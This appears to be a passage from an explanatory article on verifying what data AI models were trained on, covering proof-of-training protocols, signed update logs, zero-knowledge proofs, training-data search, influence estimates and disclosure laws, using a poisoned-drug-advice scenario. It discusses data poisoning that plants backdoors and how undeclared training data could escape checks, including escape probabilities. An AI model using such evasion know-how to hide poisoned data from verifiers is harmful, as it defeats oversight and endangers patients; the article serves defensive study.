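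The quick test relies on a model's tendency to remember recent training data slightly better than other text. It uses the loss, which is higher when the model predicts a text badly:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the document

Suppose the average loss on unseen text is 3.0, and one document's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.8 over the training interval that supposedly included it. Its memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.2, which suggests that the developer did train on it then. If many documents show no such rise, the developer probably skipped them or made up the checkpoint.

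Choi and colleagues tried this on a model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens in 18 intervals. The tests detected a training history made by joining two different runs, and another with invented checkpoints in the middle. They also detected when the developer had left out 5% of an interval's declared data.

Added data is harder to detect, because the verifier can measure memorisation only for documents in the record. But a large addition to one interval makes the weights move unusually far, so the verifier knows which interval's training to repeat. This worked when the researchers added 5% more data as computer code, or 50% more of the same kind of text.

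The quick tests used 1% of the data and 1.3% as much computation as the original training. Repeating one of the 18 intervals would add 5.6%. The verifier also needs suitable hardware and access to the developer's confidential data. The protocol doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training examples don't exist in advance.

### How small an addition can escape

Each interval in that experiment contained about 492 million tokens, so the 5% addition was about 25 million. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the earlier experiment contained 420,000 tokens, nearly 60 times fewer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't address small additions and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. If someone hid the 250 documents in one interval, a verifier who repeated two intervals at random would have an 11% chance of picking that one. Even then, the difference they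 made might be too small to distinguish from hardware noise.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every update to the weights instead of saving one checkpoint per thousand updates. Software on the developer's machines computes short fingerprints of the weights before and after each update, and of the data used. It adds these to a chain of signed records, where altering one record would invalidate the later ones. The software chooses at random whether to check an update by repeating it, and does so only after recording the update, so the developer can't know in advance which updates will go unchecked and cheat only on those.

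Training a 2-billion-parameter model took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory when 1% of updates were repeated. The method detected undeclared additions that the 2023 protocol usually missed.

Adding a document to an update changes its result, so repeating that update exposes the addition. If the software repeats a share c of updates, the chance that an addition spread over k updates escapes is:

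P(escape) = (1 − c)^k

| Updates containing undeclared documents | Chance of escape, 1% repeated | Chance of escape, 10% repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 25 | 78% | 7% |
| 250 | 8% | Almost zero |

The software would therefore probably catch 250 documents spread over 250 updates, but would probably miss them if the developer put ten in each of 25 updates. Liu and Sharma tested only additions spread evenly through training. Concentrating the documents makes the attack less efficient, though. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, attacks needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained a high proportion of them.

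The method also depends on developers being unable to tamper with software that runs on their own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make tampering difficult, but they assume this protection holds. The record begins with whatever weights the developer started from, so if a company fine-tunes someone else's model, the record won't cover what that model had already learned.

All these figures concern a developer or employee who hides data from the verifier. A stranger who posts false pages on the web doesn't need to hide anything, because the run passes every check when the developer collects the pages, lists them honestly and trains on them.

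### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that it had followed a declared procedure without revealing the data or weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each step of fine-tuning, and others that prove a single property of the training, such as that the developer applied differential privacy as declared. A hospital that had paid for that defence could then confirm that it had been used.

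Proving what happened throughout pretraining is much harder. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) cite an estimate that existing methods would multiply the computation by about 500,000. They propose a design that needs less computation, in which the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results during training and devices on the network record the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer has to prove that those steps match the hashes and the traffic.

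They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype would take about three years. Nobody has built it yet, and they list 13 unsolved problems. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

### Matching an answer to its source

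When a doctor reports a wrong answer, the developer needs to find the training documents that caused it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a search tool for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. It searches 3.2 billion training documents, containing 4.6 trillion tokens, for passages that appear word for word in an answer. For answers averaging 458 tokens, this takes about 4.5 seconds.

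The tool is fast because it searches an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows it, like words in a dictionary. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps, since each step halves the remaining range. The tool finds the longest matches, keeps those that are long or contain rare words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the question and answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

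Suppose the hospital's assistant tells the first doctor that "drug A is safe to take with drug B", and the false pages use the same words. The tool would probably find some of those pages within seconds, because drug names are rare. It might also find a page that quotes the claim to debunk it. If hundreds of pages matched, the tool would show ten of them at random.

If the assistant put the claim in its own words, the longest match might be "patients who take drug A", which could appear on thousands of harmless pages. The second doctor's discharge plan would be even harder to trace, because it never states the claim. Its matches might be phrases such as "take one tablet twice a day".

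Other researchers have run into both problems. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming a program's variables broke up the matches, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer pieces of code. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the tool on an OLMo model's moral judgments. About 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions.

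Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer. The model may have learned the claim from a differently worded page that the search didn't find.

### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to test whether a document caused an answer is to train the model again without it, but nobody can do this for billions of documents. An influence estimate approximates the result from the finished model:

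influence = g(answer) · H⁻¹ · g(document)

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction of that text. H is a table showing how these gradients change as the weights change. The score is high when training on the document would change the weights in a way that makes the answer more likely, even if the document and the answer have no phrase in common.

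The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the weights would improve the model, which is rarely true of large models. H is also too big to compute exactly, so every practical method simplifies it. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that these estimates performed poorly across various tasks.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, made the method work for a model with 8 billion parameters and all 365 million passages of its training data. They compressed each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the full set still took up 87 terabytes. At that rate, OLMo's 3.2 billion documents would need about 750 terabytes.

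They then looked for the sources of 5,415 facts. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten passages with the highest influence scores stated the fact, compared with 84.5% for an ordinary keyword search. But the passages with high influence scores affected the model more. One further training step on such a passage raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for a passage found by keyword search.

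In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on smaller models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on the same text without the sentences that seemed to support certain facts. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence estimates picked out the missing sentences. On Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. On a different dataset, at most 35% did. With one method, 66% of the top results on Wikipedia mentioned only one half.

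For drugs A and B, an influence estimate could find false pages that make the same claim in different words. It could also be run on the discharge plan to estimate which documents made "drug B" more likely at that point. But many of the results would probably be general pages about one of the drugs.

Repetition causes another difficulty. If 2,000 false pages make the same claim, removing any one of them from the training data would hardly change the model's answer. An accurate estimate of each page's influence could therefore be low even though the pages together caused the error.

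A wrong answer may not come from a false source. Chang and colleagues examined 1,592 questions that their model got wrong and found passages supporting the wrong answer for only 28.5% of them. Many of those answers were acceptable alternatives. More often, the model seemed to have guessed from partial information, for example by associating a person's name with a nationality.

This also makes it harder to confirm a source by removing it from the training data. By Sindlinger and colleagues' figures, their first Wikipedia model knew about 660 of the facts its data supported. The model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 of those right, perhaps because it guessed from related text or because the filter had missed some sentences. If most drug pairs are safe together, a model that had never read about drugs A and B might still guess that they are safe together.

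*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that scores how much each word of a fine-tuning document influenced the model, so it could pick out a false comment under a long article. But attribution methods can give different results, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people could choose whichever method supports their case. For example, a hospital suing over a harmful answer and the developer it sues could each present a different list of sources.

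### Signed models and data inventories

A digital signature lets a hospital confirm that the model files it downloaded are the ones the developer released. If an attacker edited a few facts in a public medical model and uploaded it again, the hospital could detect the change by checking for the original developer's signature. But the signature would still be valid if the model had learned a false claim in training. A hospital that uses a model over the internet never receives the files, so it would need the developer to prove which model produced each answer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* describes systems that can do this.

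A data inventory lists the datasets behind a model, with their versions, sources and processing. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for software inventories, both have fields for training data. An inventory that names a web crawl, however, doesn't reveal which pages the developer kept.

A developer can use a Merkle tree to commit to the exact training documents without publishing them. The developer hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. Publishing that hash fixes the whole dataset. To prove that a page was in it, the developer reveals the page and one hash from each level of the tree, or 32 hashes for a dataset of 3.2 billion documents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes that such a record can show that nobody has altered it, but not that the developer trained the model correctly.

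### What the law requires developers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty began in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Developers must also keep technical documentation for regulators, describing where the data came from, how they selected it and how they looked for unsuitable sources.

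California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners, the approximate amount of data, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

Neither summary would help a hospital find the false pages about drugs A and B. The European list might omit the pages' domains if they were on obscure websites, and if the false claims were in comments under newspaper articles, it might name the newspaper without indicating a problem. Neither law requires developers of general-purpose models to check whether the claims in their training data are true. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which don't yet apply, call for data that is as free of errors as possible.

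Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that regulators also have to rely on developers' own reports for enforcement, because no working technology can verify claims about the largest training runs.

Outsiders can test whether a model shows signs of having been trained on a particular document. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found stronger signs for post-training data than for pretraining data. This may be because a document used in only a few updates leaves a weak trace, which would make a false web page especially hard to detect this way.

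### An accurate record of false data

Suppose the developer of the hospital's assistant used every one of these tools and hid nothing. The false pages were already online when its crawler collected them:

| Question | What can answer it | Answer for the false pages |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change the data after the developer recorded it? | Hashes and signatures | No |
| Did the developer use other data as well? | Repeated training and logs of every update | No, the pages are in the declared data |
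| Which documents taught the model this claim? | Text matching and influence estimates | Perhaps these pages, among many others |
| Is the claim correct? | A drug database or a pharmacist | No |

The developer could pass every check in the first two rows and still release an assistant that puts drugs A and B in the same discharge plan. But verified records would let outsiders check the facts. A group of hospitals could compare the declared data with its own drug database, knowing that the developer hadn't held back a large part of the training data. The hospitals would need access to the documents themselves, which neither the European nor the Californian summary provides.
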